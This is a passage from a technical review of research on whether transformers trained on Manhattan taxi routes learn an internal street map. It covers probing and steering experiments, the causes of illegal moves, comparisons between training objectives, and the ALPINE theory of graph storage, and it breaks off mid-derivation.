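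Two further tests address where each street leads. In the steering test, the researchers replace the first vectors of a ride with averages to remove its particulars. They then add the direction for one intersection where the current position is normally stored, feed in a move such as "north", and see which intersection's direction grows most at the next token. Over 8,934 streets, the correct next intersection ranked first among all 4,516 candidates 76.6% of the time and in the top five 93.3% of the time. These streets start from 3,820 intersections, each with at least two exits. A mechanism that ignored the move would pick the same neighbour for every move from a given intersection, so it could be right for at most 43% of the streets. The network must therefore be combining the intersection with the move. The set-up is artificial, though, since the model normally processes a whole ride, and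 an error may reflect the unusual input more than a street missing from the model.

The probing test uses ordinary rides. Beckmann and colleagues trained eight linear probes, one for each compass move. Each probe uses the current vector to predict the direction of the corner that its move would reach. They fitted the probes on three quarters of the starting intersections and tested them on the rest. At layer 15 the probes picked the right corner 89.2% of the time, including for moves the taxi did not make. With shuffled targets, accuracy fell to 0.03%.

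The same probe is used for "north" at every corner, so it can't contain a list of streets. But if the vectors encode latitude and longitude, the probe could learn to shift the position north by about a block, and the matching step would then find the nearest real corner. Some of the 89.2% could therefore come from the layout of the corners rather than from stored connections. This objection applies less to the steering test, where the model itself produces the next corner, but the score there is lower. Together with the evidence from the exits, the two tests make a strong case that the model holds most of Manhattan's adjacency matrix, though they don't show that every street is right.

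### Tracking the taxi

The prompt gives the location only once, at the origin, so the model has to update it with each move. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model relies mainly on its own recent estimates of the location, although it could instead add up all the moves from the origin each time.

They took rides of 27 to 34 moves and erased the location from the vectors of all earlier moves, leaving the origin, the destination and the latest move intact. Decoding accuracy at the current move dropped from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they erased the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, it stayed at 99.8%. They then put some of the earlier positions back:

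| Earlier positions left in place | Current intersection decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8% |
| Most recent one | 60.0% |
| Last six | 91.7% |
| Last twenty | 99.2% |
| All | 99.8% |

The model evidently uses several past positions to compute the current one, though the most recent would be enough if it simply advanced the last corner by one move. The architecture suggests one possible reason. Each layer can only use what the previous layer computed at earlier tokens, so by layer 18 the model can have made at most 18 updates in a row, while a ride may last 100 moves. On long rides, some updates must therefore cover several moves at once. On rides of two to four moves, the model could do without past positions 69.2% of the time, presumably by working from the origin.

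Reading a window of past positions partly protects against a single bad estimate, but it also lets a run of bad estimates spoil later ones.

### A compass instead of a route plan

Once the model has the location and the exits, it still has to choose an exit. Beckmann and colleagues found that much of this choice depends on a plane in the model's activity that encodes the straight-line direction to the goal. They call this plane the goal compass.

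To find the plane, they subtracted each intersection's average from the vectors recorded there, so that the identity of the corner would not interfere. They sorted what was left into 16 bins according to the bearing of the goal. Write $\theta_b$ for the bearing at the middle of bin $b$ and $\mu_b$ for the centred average of the vectors in it. Each axis is a weighted sum of the 16 averages,

$$a_f=\sum_{b} f(\theta_b)\,\mu_b ,$$

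where $f$ is the cosine for one axis and the sine for the other. Scaled to unit length, the axes work like the east and north axes of a chart, and the angle of a vector within the plane gives the model's estimate of the bearing. On held-out rides the median error was 18.1°.

The researchers then set the compass to a chosen bearing at every move, let the taxi make up to 12 legal moves, and compared the direction it had travelled with that bearing. The median error was again 18.1°, while the best route on the real streets would have come within about 1°. Steering worked in all 16 directions they tried, and it worked best along Manhattan's long axis.

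Removing the compass cut the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away from 94% to 23%, yet more than 99% of the moves remained legal. For goals three to six moves away, the share fell only to 68%, but a ride counted as a success if it passed through the goal within 128 moves, so some of these taxis may have found it by wandering. Removing a random plane made almost no difference. Legality and direction therefore come from largely separate parts of the activity. The corner's vector supplies the possible turns, and the compass favours the ones that point towards the goal.

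This is similar to the rule-follower in the first section, who heads for the goal and takes whatever street is available. The model could produce all of these results without searching the street map for a route. In a city as regular as Manhattan, a good sense of direction and reliable knowledge of the exits from each intersection will usually get a taxi to its destination, and training on random walks does little to encourage a more efficient method. On 120 pairs of endpoints between 10 and 25 moves apart, the model's successful trips meandered, averaging 3.7 times the length of the shortest path.

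Beckmann and colleagues also found a direction in the model's activity that separates rides about to end at the goal from rides that pass through it and carry on. Pushing the activity towards ending cut the average route length to 1.26 times the shortest path, although the share of rides that finished at the goal fell from 95% to 89%. So the model can produce fairly direct routes with the map and compass it already has, and its detours come from training on random walks.

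Another direction signals arrival. It was active at 93% of the stops the model made in the right place. On rides that stopped in the wrong place or reached the limit without stopping, it was active only 13% of the time, even though the model gave the end token a high probability. Those rides had a median length of 99 moves, about as long as the longest in training. Most of them seem to have ended because of their length, not because the model mistook another corner for the goal.

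### Too many corners for the space

With all this stored, the model still produces routes along streets that don't exist. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to the way the intersections share space inside the model.

The model's 4,516 intersection directions share only 1,600 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. This arrangement is called superposition. The directions are packed more tightly than necessary, since 244 dimensions capture 90% of the variation among the intersections. The cosine between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 is perpendicular.

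Suppose the taxi is at $T$. Let $w$ be the strength of the signal along the true direction, which Beckmann and colleagues call the write, and let $L$ be a wrong corner whose direction has cosine $c$ with that of $T$. The signal for $T$ spills over onto $L$, and unrelated activity adds noise to both readings:

$$\text{reading for } T = w + n_T, \qquad \text{reading for } L = c\,w + n_L .$$

The model reads the wrong corner when the noise difference $n_L - n_T$ exceeds the margin $(1-c)\,w$. In a healthy state, the write $w$ is around 430 and the typical noise is around 51, in the same units. With $c = 0.67$, the margin is about 142, nearly three times the noise. If the write fell to 250 and the noise rose to 80, the margin would be about 83, and ordinary noise could cause a wrong reading. Even rare fluctuations matter, because many other corners could be read in place of the correct one.

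The noise points only slightly more towards intersections one to three moves away than towards the rest of Manhattan, and most of it changes from one visit to the next. It therefore does not appear to reflect reasonable uncertainty between nearby intersections.

The signal tends to weaken when the ride is long and the goal is still far away. In the random-walk data, the destination is wherever the walk ends, and no walk lasts much beyond 100 moves, so a taxi that has made 60 moves is almost never 20 or more moves from its goal. Only 0.1% of positions on held-out rides are that far along and that far from the goal. When the researchers chose endpoints at random from across the city, as in the 2024 map drawings, the share rose to 5.4%, and those positions produced 57.4% of the departures from the street graph.

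An experiment with swapped destinations suggests that distance to the destination itself affects the strength of the write. Beckmann and colleagues kept the origin and moves of 800 rides fixed and changed only the stated goal, from one at most five moves away to one at least 30 moves away. The write became weaker in 86.5% of cases, but they can't say why. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of distance, because a distant goal also makes the route so far look less probable, and improbable routes are also associated with weaker signals.

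### Four ways to take an impossible turn

Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by the state of the activity just before each one. They did the same for the detour test and for the continuations in the compression test. The table gives the share of illegal moves in each category.

| State before the illegal move | Random endpoints | Detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent slip:* the true corner still has the strongest signal | 23.9% | 9.0% | 21.7% |
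| *Fatal slip:* a wrong corner with a similar direction is strongest | 24.7% | 32.7% | 24.9% |
| *Full corruption:* a wrong corner with an unrelated direction is strongest | 28.7% | 49.0% | 39.4% |
| *Give-up:* a signal for stopping is active | 16.2% | 9.2% | 13.7% |

In most of the remaining cases with random endpoints, sampling had by chance picked a move from a group of moves whose combined probability was below 0.1%.

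In fatal slips and full corruption, the model clearly no longer tracks the taxi's location. These account for just over half of the failures with random endpoints and about four fifths of those on detours. An intervention supports the claim that losing the location causes the failures. On 400 long rides that were going well, the researchers added the direction of a wrong corner that was already weakly active. At the highest strength, the model's preferred move became illegal at the true corner in 48% of cases, and every one of those moves was legal at the wrong corner. Adding the true corner's direction caused no illegal moves, and adding random directions caused them in 12% of cases.

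Silent slips fit the explanation less easily, because the location still decodes correctly. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the wrong corners with weaker signals jointly push the model towards an exit that the true corner lacks. They count a case as a silent slip if the illegal move is legal at any other corner among the 13 with the strongest signals. This rule is lenient, because the move is legal at a random corner 32% of the time, so a dozen corners chosen independently would include at least one where it is legal about 99% of the time. The better evidence is that the move is legal at the strongest wrong corner in 55% of cases, which is well above 32% but far from a full explanation.

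Two repairs provide more support. One removed the noise from the dimensions that encode position while keeping the true signal, and the other raised a weak signal to a healthy level. On detour and compression rides, both repairs made illegal moves less likely in all four categories, including silent slips. Random edits of the same size removed at most 9% of the probability given to illegal moves on the detour rides.

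Another fault in the give-up cases is that the whole vector is unusually large. Shrinking the excess outside the position and stopping dimensions lowered the probability of an illegal move by 15 percentage points more than random edits did. Suppressing the stopping signal alone barely helped. That experiment used only 32 rides, so the cause remains fairly uncertain.

### Why many slips do no harm

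Decoding the taxi's location from the nearest average gives the wrong corner far more often than the taxi makes an illegal move. With random endpoints, the decoded location is wrong at 1.52% of moves, or about one in 66, but only 8.5% of those rides include an illegal move.

The model goes wrong partly because it tends to give similar directions to intersections with the same legal exits, a pattern that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. For 61% of intersections, the one with the most similar direction has exactly the same exits. When an algorithm sorted the directions into 104 clusters, the number of distinct sets of exits, the clusters matched groups of intersections with identical exits much better than they matched groups of nearby intersections (0.57 against 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Among intersections with the same exits, those close together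 on the map have somewhat more similar directions than those far apart.

The six-corner town shows why this helps. If the taxi is at F and the model's activity briefly points to C, the next move is still west and legal. The mistake would start to matter only at the following corner, E, but the model also has the positions from before the slip, and these point to E.

Experiments give some support to the second half of that explanation. Beckmann and colleagues took 400 cases where the model recovered at the very next move and cut the model's context window to the last three positions. The model then found the right corner only 43.5% of the time, compared with 74% for matched rides without a slip, so it evidently uses earlier positions to recover. In a larger sample of rides, the model returned to the right corner within five moves after about two thirds of its slips.

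Packing also makes the model more likely to confuse corners with the same exits, because it reduces the angles between them. These confusions are harmless, and the tradeoff may prevent some of the dangerous ones.

### The behavioural tests again

These findings change what the 2024 tests appear to measure. When the detour test replaces three quarters of the moves with the least likely legal alternatives, the taxi spends much of the ride far from its goal. Almost a third of the positions on these rides come after at least 40 moves with at least 20 still to go, compared with 0.4% on ordinary held-out rides. The routes are also very improbable, which is associated with a weaker position signal. The failures do not seem to come from the moves being forced, since the signal changed about as much after the model's own moves as after imposed ones.

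The model scored only 0.50 on the compression test, even though it hardly ever confused two different states. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection with the same goal. Both routes decoded to the correct intersection in all 146 pairs, but 94 pairs still failed the test. In those pairs, the model had merged the two routes correctly, and the disagreement arose later, somewhere in the continuations.

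In a controlled version they took 60 intersections, fixed two 12-move routes to each, and changed only the goal:

| Moves to the goal | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.40 |
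| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

A longer continuation gives a pair more chances to fail, but length is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In the last three rows, the continuations are almost equally long, yet the score drops from 0.70 to 0.17 and illegal moves become nearly eight times as frequent. The model's errors depend on the details of the ride, so an illegal move whose probability is above the threshold after one route will often fall below it after the other. With 30 continuations per pair, one such move is enough to make the pair fail. The low score therefore mostly reflects how often the model makes illegal moves after two routes meet, and is weak evidence about whether it recognises that they have met.

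If the model fails because it loses track of its position, supplying the correct position should reduce the failures. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the true intersection at layer 11 after every move and reran all three tests. The last column shows the share of the original failures that this removed.

| Test | Normal | With the true position added | Failures removed |
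|---|---|---|---|
| Random endpoints: rides that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detours: rides that end at the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The edit improves every score, which would be surprising if the model's street map were scrambled. It works well against impossible turns on rides with random endpoints, but about three quarters of the failures on detours remain. The edit cannot fix some of these, because the model stops in the wrong place on 11% of detour rides, and this can happen even when it has its position right. The edit also does not remove the noise, and later layers may corrupt the signal again. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not establish them, so the claim that localisation explains the detour failures is weaker than the claim that the model has a map.

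### What remains of the 2024 conclusion

The model still fails to recover Manhattan by the definition that Vafa and colleagues used, which considers only outputs. It still fails to reach distant destinations roughly one time in five. Their warning that excellent performance on familiar trips is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones also holds. The 2026 results help explain why, because they show that the model's errors are concentrated in situations that training almost never included.

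We can no longer infer an incoherent internal map from incoherent routes, at least for this network. The random-walk model has an accurate map but gives directions that become unreliable on long trips, which is closer to the reverse of what MIT had reported. Beckmann and colleagues found much weaker maps in the two models trained on shortest paths, so the original interpretation may be closer to the truth for those two.

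The worry about scientific use remains in a modified form. Vafa and colleagues had hoped that a sequence model might one day yield a map of an unsurveyed city. The map inside the random-walk model is accurate, but Beckmann and colleagues needed the real map to find it, because they had to know which moves led to an intersection before they could average the activity there. A researcher with only the rides couldn't do this and would have to reconstruct the map from the routes the model generates, which produces a tangle of streets.

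Two of the 2024 results also lack a full explanation. First, Vafa and colleagues found false streets even in maps drawn from 50,000 rides with ordinary endpoints, where long rides far from the goal should be very rare. A few errors might be enough to produce these streets, since a false street stays on the map once it is drawn, but Beckmann and colleagues do not examine those rides. Second, in a control, randomly mislabelled moves produced a much cleaner map than the model's own errors did. Beckmann and colleagues do not discuss this control either, but the difference could arise because the model loses track of the taxi's position. Redrawing the map from rides on which the model receives the taxi's true position after every move would test this directly, by showing how many of the false streets disappear.

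## Which training data and objectives produce a better map?

All three models were trained with plain next-token prediction, but the one trained on random walks learned a much better map than the two trained on efficient routes, which suggests that the data made the difference. Several groups have changed the training objective instead, because predicting one move at a time may do too little to train a transformer to keep track of its state. On the evidence so far, the choice of routes matters much more than the choice of objective.

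### Efficient routes and wandering ones

Beckmann and colleagues applied their internal measurements to all three 2024 taxi models, using held-out rides of the kind each model had trained on.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections for which teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
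| Streets whose far end a probe recovers | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right exits | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The compass differs least between the models, which makes sense because efficient routes mostly head towards the goal. The rest of the map is far weaker in the two models trained on such routes. On the fourth row they score 18% and 22%, not much better than the 9.6% from guessing the most common set of exits everywhere.

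A model can encode location despite low decoding scores. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained linear probe found the right intersection 92.3% of the time, while the nearest average found it only 53.9% of the time. This suggests that the information is present, but not as one stable direction per intersection. The street scores are also hard to interpret, because probes of the same design identified even the current intersection only 50.3% and 33.2% of the time in these two models. The models may therefore encode a street even when a probe fails to find the next intersection.

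Random walks should teach a model more than shortest paths, because the origin and destination of a shortest path determine the whole route. A model could in principle predict every move from the origin, the destination and the number of moves so far, without tracking the taxi's position. Vafa and colleagues suspected that this determinism might limit learning, and added random traffic partly for that reason. The endpoints of a random walk don't determine most of the turns, so the model has to follow the moves the taxi made.

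Random walks also provide more information about each corner. In the six-corner town, an efficient trip through B to E or F always turns south at B, while a random walk with many moves still to go leaves B by each of its three streets about equally often. The best prediction at B is then close to a list of B's exits, which is one row of the adjacency matrix. Random walks reach the same corner with the same goal by many routes, which gives the model examples of histories it should treat alike.

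### Is it the routes or the quantity?

The random-walk set has about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-path set, and the model trained on it has about 17 times as many weights. Either difference could explain some of the gap in map quality. The noisy model is a fairer comparison because it has the same 48-layer design as the random-walk model and was trained on more tokens (8.4 billion over five passes through its data, against 4.7 billion in one pass), but its map is still poor.

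Two later experiments are also evidence against explaining the results by scale alone. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model on 30 passes through the shortest-path data, or about 3.6 billion tokens. Its compression score was 0.108, almost the same as the 0.10 from 2024. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a random-walk model with only 88 million weights, about the size of the 2024 shortest-path model. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode 99.7% of its intersections.

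The case for training on wandering routes is strong, but part of their advantage may come from better coverage of the city. The random-walk set has three times as many different routes as the noisy set, and its walks start evenly all over Manhattan, whereas taxi trips cluster where passengers are. None of these experiments trains identical networks on equal numbers of efficient and wandering routes between the same endpoints.

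Othello shows a similar contrast. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random legal games and the other on games from championship tournaments. Both did well on the older diagnostics. The new ones separated them:

| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
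| Valid games with 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Valid games with 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Strong players avoid bad moves, so their games contain little evidence that such moves are legal. But the comparison has the same weaknesses as the one in Manhattan. A computer can generate unlimited random games, while the supply of tournament games is fixed. The compression test also takes its boards from random games, which look unlike championship games. Even so, the championship model fails a third of the time when only 1% of moves are changed, which suggests that it depends heavily on familiar play.

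### Exits before places

To see how a map develops, Beckmann and colleagues trained a 48-layer model of the smaller design on random walks and measured it at twelve points during training. Five of them show the pattern:

| Training updates | Intersections with the right exits | Compass error | Intersections decoded on at least 90% of visits | Streets recovered by probe | Rides staying on real streets |
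|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% | 95.0% |

The model learns legal moves and the direction of the goal early, and precise location much later. Beckmann and colleagues infer that it first sorts intersections into groups with the same exits and then learns to tell the members of each group apart. The geometry supports this inference. The share of intersections whose direction lies closest to the average of their own exit group rises from 45% at 200 updates to 98% at 10,000, then falls to 89% as the directions spread out. The loss would also be expected to produce this order, since the exits affect the next prediction, while the exact intersection often matters only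 several moves later.

Part of the delay may come from the measurements, because the exits come from averaged vectors, whereas decoding has to work on each visit. At 1,500 updates, the averages already contain the right exits for most corners, yet hardly any ride stays on real streets. Both can be true, since a ride of 85 moves with a 4% chance of error at each one would finish without an error only about 3% of the time. The order comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a model can pass through a stage much like the rule-follower of the first section, with a sense of direction and a list of exits, before it has a detailed map.

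### What next-token training leaves out

The theoretical case for a different objective starts from the idea of a belief state, a summary of the past that is as useful as the whole past for predicting the future. In the definition that Teoh and colleagues use, $b_t = g(X_{1:t})$ is a belief state for the tokens $X_1,\dots,X_t$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T})\mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T})\mid X_{1:t}]$$

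for every bounded function $f$ of the tokens still to come. For random walks through Manhattan, the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far are enough.

A transformer can predict the next token perfectly without putting a belief state in its final vector. Suppose one taxi is at C in the six-corner town and another is at F, both bound for A. Both must go west, so their final vectors could be identical. The exits differ after that move, but the model can use attention to look back at the origin and all the moves and work out the new location. It therefore doesn't need to store the difference between C and F in the vector that produced "west". A recurrent network carries only one vector from each step to the next, so if the two vectors were identical, it could not recover the difference later.

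*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some sequence distributions, there are next-token predictors in which the input to the output step is not a belief state. It proves the same for models that predict several tokens at once. Neither objective therefore guarantees a belief state, but the theorems do not show that trained transformers usually lack one.

Some models represent more about the underlying state than they need to predict the next token. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examined transformers trained on the output of small random processes with hidden states. In one process, every third bit is determined by the two random bits before it, and different belief states often lead to the same next-token probabilities. The transformer still represented the belief states linearly, and differences in next-token probability accounted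 for only 31% of the variation in the distances between its representations. Similarly, the middle layers of the random-walk taxi model contain far more information about the taxi's location than the model needs to predict the next turn.

### Forcing histories into a fixed set of codes

One way to guarantee compression is to build it into the network. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) does this for an agent wandering through a room of 15 by 20 squares. The squares have only four colours, and one patch of 16 squares appears twice, so the agent cannot tell where it is from what it sees. The model predicts the next colour from the colours and moves so far.

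At each step the network replaces the transformer's output vector with the nearest of 1,000 learned code vectors. A small prediction network then receives only that code and the next move, so all the useful information about the past has to fit into one code, a restriction called a discrete bottleneck. After training, Dedieu and colleagues counted how often each move led from one code to another and kept the frequent transitions. These transitions form an explicit graph, and they ran a standard shortest-path algorithm on it.

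With one-step prediction the graph was poor. Two squares whose neighbours have matching colours predict the same next colour for every move, so the model can give them the same code. Merging them creates shortcuts that don't exist in the room. Predicting the next three colours separated most such squares, and so did predicting the next code:

| Model | Next colour correct | Finds a route better than the agent's own walk |
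|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% |
| Bottleneck, one colour ahead | 98.9% | 6.6% |
| Bottleneck, three colours ahead | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Bottleneck, one colour and the next code | 98.7% | 99.2% |

The four models predict colours almost equally well, so next-step accuracy is again weak evidence about the map. The ordinary transformer's poor score does not show that it lacked a map, because it had to search by generating 100 random continuations, while the others had a path-finding program.

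Dedieu and colleagues built their map from the codes alone, without the true layout that Beckmann and colleagues needed. That would suit an unsurveyed city, though a room of 300 squares is far smaller than Manhattan. Training was also delicate, since models in simulated 3D rooms failed to learn with a single bottleneck and needed four in parallel.

### Predicting several moves ahead

Multi-token prediction keeps the ordinary transformer and asks more of each vector. During training, extra layers $\mathcal{T}^{(k-1)}$ use the vector $h_n$ at position $n$ to predict the token $k$ steps ahead, for every $k$ up to some limit $K$:

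$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTP}} = -\log p(u_{n+1}\mid h_n) - \sum_{k=2}^{K}\log p\big(u_{n+k}\mid \mathcal{T}^{(k-1)}(h_n)\big).$$

The extra layers are needed only during training. In the example of C and F, predicting two moves ahead would already help, because the moves available after "west" differ.

Zhong and colleagues argue that this objective pulls together the vectors of histories that share a future, as compression requires. But they also found that it can strengthen steps that appear in no training trajectory. When they trained a small linear model on two trajectories of the form P → R → T and Q → S → T, the training signal for T also strengthened the step from P to S, because R and S both lead to T. On a 100-node street graph, looking four steps ahead instead of one reduced the total probability the model gave to legal moves from 99.8% to 98.9%.

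Their remedy adds a penalty on the predicted vectors themselves,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \sum_{k=2}^{K}\big\|\mathcal{T}^{(k-1)}(h_n)-h_{n+k-1}\big\|^2,$$

so that each one resembles the vector the transformer computes after reading the true intermediate steps. A further term pulls it towards the model's own vector for the target token. On the small street graph this brought the probability of legal moves back up to 99.4%.

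In Manhattan the gains were modest. Zhong and colleagues used the shortest-path data and predicted up to eight moves ahead. The compression score rose from 0.108 with ordinary training to 0.114 with multi-token prediction and 0.143 with the added penalties. Success with 1% random detours rose from 69% to 72% and then 73%. Of the distinctions the model drew between states, the share that were real fell from 0.36 to 0.29, and the penalties did not restore it. The better objective evidently did little to make up for training on efficient routes.

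The method might also work less well on random walks. The extra layers do not receive the moves between the current position and the predicted one. On a shortest path those moves are nearly predictable, but on a random walk the taxi could be at many corners several moves later, and a single predicted vector can't match them all.

### Predicting the next internal state

Next-latent prediction, the method of Teoh and colleagues, avoids this problem by supplying the move. Training works as follows:

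1. The transformer reads a route and computes its final-layer vector $h_t$ at every position. The usual next-token loss applies.
2. A small separate network receives $h_t$ and the true next token $X_{t+1}$, but nothing else about the past. It predicts the transformer's next vector as $\hat h_{t+1} = h_t + f_\psi(h_t, X_{t+1})$.
3. A second loss measures the distance between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the vector $h_{t+1}$ that the transformer computes once it has read the token. The training procedure treats $h_{t+1}$ as fixed here, which discourages the trivial solution of making all vectors alike.
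4. The small network can continue from its own prediction and the next true token, for $d$ steps in all. In the taxi experiment $d$ was 8.
5. A third loss compares the token probabilities that follow from the predicted vectors with those that follow from the real ones.

The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_h\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next vector}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token agreement}},$$

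with $\lambda_h = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{KL}} = 0.1$ for the taxi rides. The small network is needed only in training, and the transformer then generates routes in the usual way.

This adds pressure to distinguish the two taxis at C and F. If their vectors were identical, the small network would predict the same next vector for both after "west". But the real next vectors have to differ, because B and E have different exits. The only way to reduce the error is to give C and F different vectors one step earlier.

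Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token and next-vector predictions are both perfect, $h_t$ must be a belief state, even with $d=1$. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. The second-to-last vector is a belief state because it gives the right probabilities for the last token, the only one left to predict. If $h_{k+1}$ is a belief state, then $h_k$ is too, because it gives the right probabilities for the next token and, together with that token, yields $h_{k+1}$.

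The theorem guarantees that the vector keeps everything relevant to the future, but not that it discards everything else. A complete copy of the route would also be a belief state under the definition, even though it would differ between two routes to the same corner. Any pressure to merge such routes has to come from the limited size of the vectors and the simplicity of the small network, so the compression score has to be determined by experiment.

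### The gains in Manhattan

Teoh and colleagues compared four objectives on the random-walk data, including joint multi-token prediction, which predicts each later move from the current vector and the true moves in between. The last column estimates how many dimensions the final vectors effectively use.

| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours | Effective dimensions |
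|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 58 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% | 216 |
| Next latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 53 |

Next-latent prediction scores best or ties for best on every measure, and the map reconstructed from its routes has fewer false streets, most of which are short. But multi-token prediction does just as well on detours, even though it isn't guaranteed to produce a belief state and compresses no better than ordinary training. The scores come without margins of error.

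The 0.71 is hard to compare with the 0.50 that Vafa and colleagues reported in 2024, because the setups differ and even the ordinary model in the new comparison scores 0.65. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one. Their models have 48 layers, four times as many as the smaller 2024 design, but are much narrower than the 48-layer model behind the 0.50. They also limited the test to endpoints at most 50 moves apart, while the 2024 test allowed up to 100. Compression falls steeply with distance to the goal, so this last change alone could raise the score considerably.

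Beckmann and colleagues later ran the original 2024 tests on the released models. With ordinary training, the small model scored 0.523 on compression and the large one 0.524, so the apparent improvement on this measure seems to come mostly from the easier endpoints. The gain on detours held up better. The small model completed 77.5% of adversarial detour rides and the large one 63.1%, perhaps because the small one trained for longer.

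On the same tests, next-latent prediction raised compression only from 0.523 to 0.556 and detour success from 77.5% to 78.5%. The gains may be smaller because distant goals cause failures that neither objective addresses. Slower recovery from errors may be another reason. In the internal measurements, the model trained with next-latent prediction lost the taxi's position on 0.24% of moves, compared with 0.56% for the comparison model, but it recovered within five moves only 77% of the time, compared with 91%. Multiplying each model's loss rate by its share of failed recoveries gives roughly five losses per 10,000 moves that either model fails to correct within five moves.

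The largest internal difference is in the streets. The probe for the next corner is right 94.8% of the time after next-latent training and 81.9% after ordinary training. This gap may partly reflect the objective itself, which trains the model to make the next vector easy to predict from the current vector and the move. The steering test for streets favors ordinary training instead, with the correct corner in the top five for 39.7% of streets, compared with 17.5% after next-latent training. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more, because scores on the steering test also fell late in ordinary training while navigation was improving. They suspect that a set-up with only one past position works poorly for a fully trained model. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether next-latent prediction teaches a model more streets or only makes the same streets easier for a probe to read.

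## How can predicting the next step store a graph in a model's weights?

The taxi models are too large for anyone to calculate what training should put in their weights, but a single-layer transformer is simple enough. In *ALPINE*, Wang and colleagues worked out how such a model could store a graph and what next-token training would and wouldn't teach it. They then looked for the same structure in trained models. Their routes use place names, so the model doesn't have to track its location, and the study concerns only what it learns about the graph.

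### A route-finder with two tables

Each training sequence lists the source $s$, the target $t$ and then the path. At test time, the model receives only "s t" for a new pair and has to write the path.

Wang and colleagues start from a handwritten algorithm for this task. It uses the adjacency matrix $A$ and a reachability matrix $R$, arranged so that $R_{t,k}=1$ if place $k$ can reach target $t$. From the current place $i$, the algorithm works as follows:

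1. List every place $k$ with $A_{i,k}=1$ and $R_{t,k}=1$.
2. Move to one of them at random.
3. Repeat until the current place is $t$.

The list is never empty, because any place that can reach the target has at least one exit that leads towards it. The graphs in the main experiments have one-way connections and no loops, so the route must eventually end, though it may not be short. The algorithm never searches ahead, because $R$ already contains what a search would find.

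Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out this algorithm. For any graph and any $\varepsilon>0$, a transformer with one layer, one attention head and vectors about as long as the number of places can write a valid path for every reachable pair with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In their construction, every place has its own coordinate, and an extra coordinate marks the second token, which is the target. Attention puts nearly all its weight on the marked token and adds $c$ times the target's row of $R$ to the residual stream. The MLP adds $c$ times the current place's row of $A$. A place that appears in both rows scores $2c$, and any other place scores at most $c+1$. With $c=10$, the softmax gives each wrong place less than one eight-thousandth of the probability of a right one, and a larger $c$ reduces the error further.

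The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate matter.

### How training fills the tables

To study training, Wang and colleagues simplify the model. They fix the attention on the target, remove the normalisation steps, replace the MLP with a single matrix $W^M$ and give every place its own coordinate. Multiplying a vector that has a single 1 by a matrix picks out one row of the matrix. The current place $i$ therefore contributes row $i$ of $W^M$, and the target $j$ contributes row $j$ of the attention's value matrix $W^V$. The score of a possible next place $k$ is the sum of the two entries, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

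$$p(k\mid i,j)=\frac{\exp\big(W^M_{i,k}+W^V_{j,k}\big)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp\big(W^M_{i,\ell}+W^V_{j,\ell}\big)}.$$

Let $N_{i,j,k}$ be the number of training steps that go from $i$ to $k$ on trips to $j$, and let $N_{i,j}=\sum_k N_{i,j,k}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i,j,k}N_{i,j,k}\log p(k\mid i,j).$$

The logarithm of $p$ is the score minus the logarithm of the denominator. Raising $W^M_{i,k}$ by a small amount raises the score of every step from $i$ to $k$ by that amount, and raises the logarithm of the denominator by $p(k\mid i,j)$ times that amount for every step that leaves $i$. The gradient is therefore

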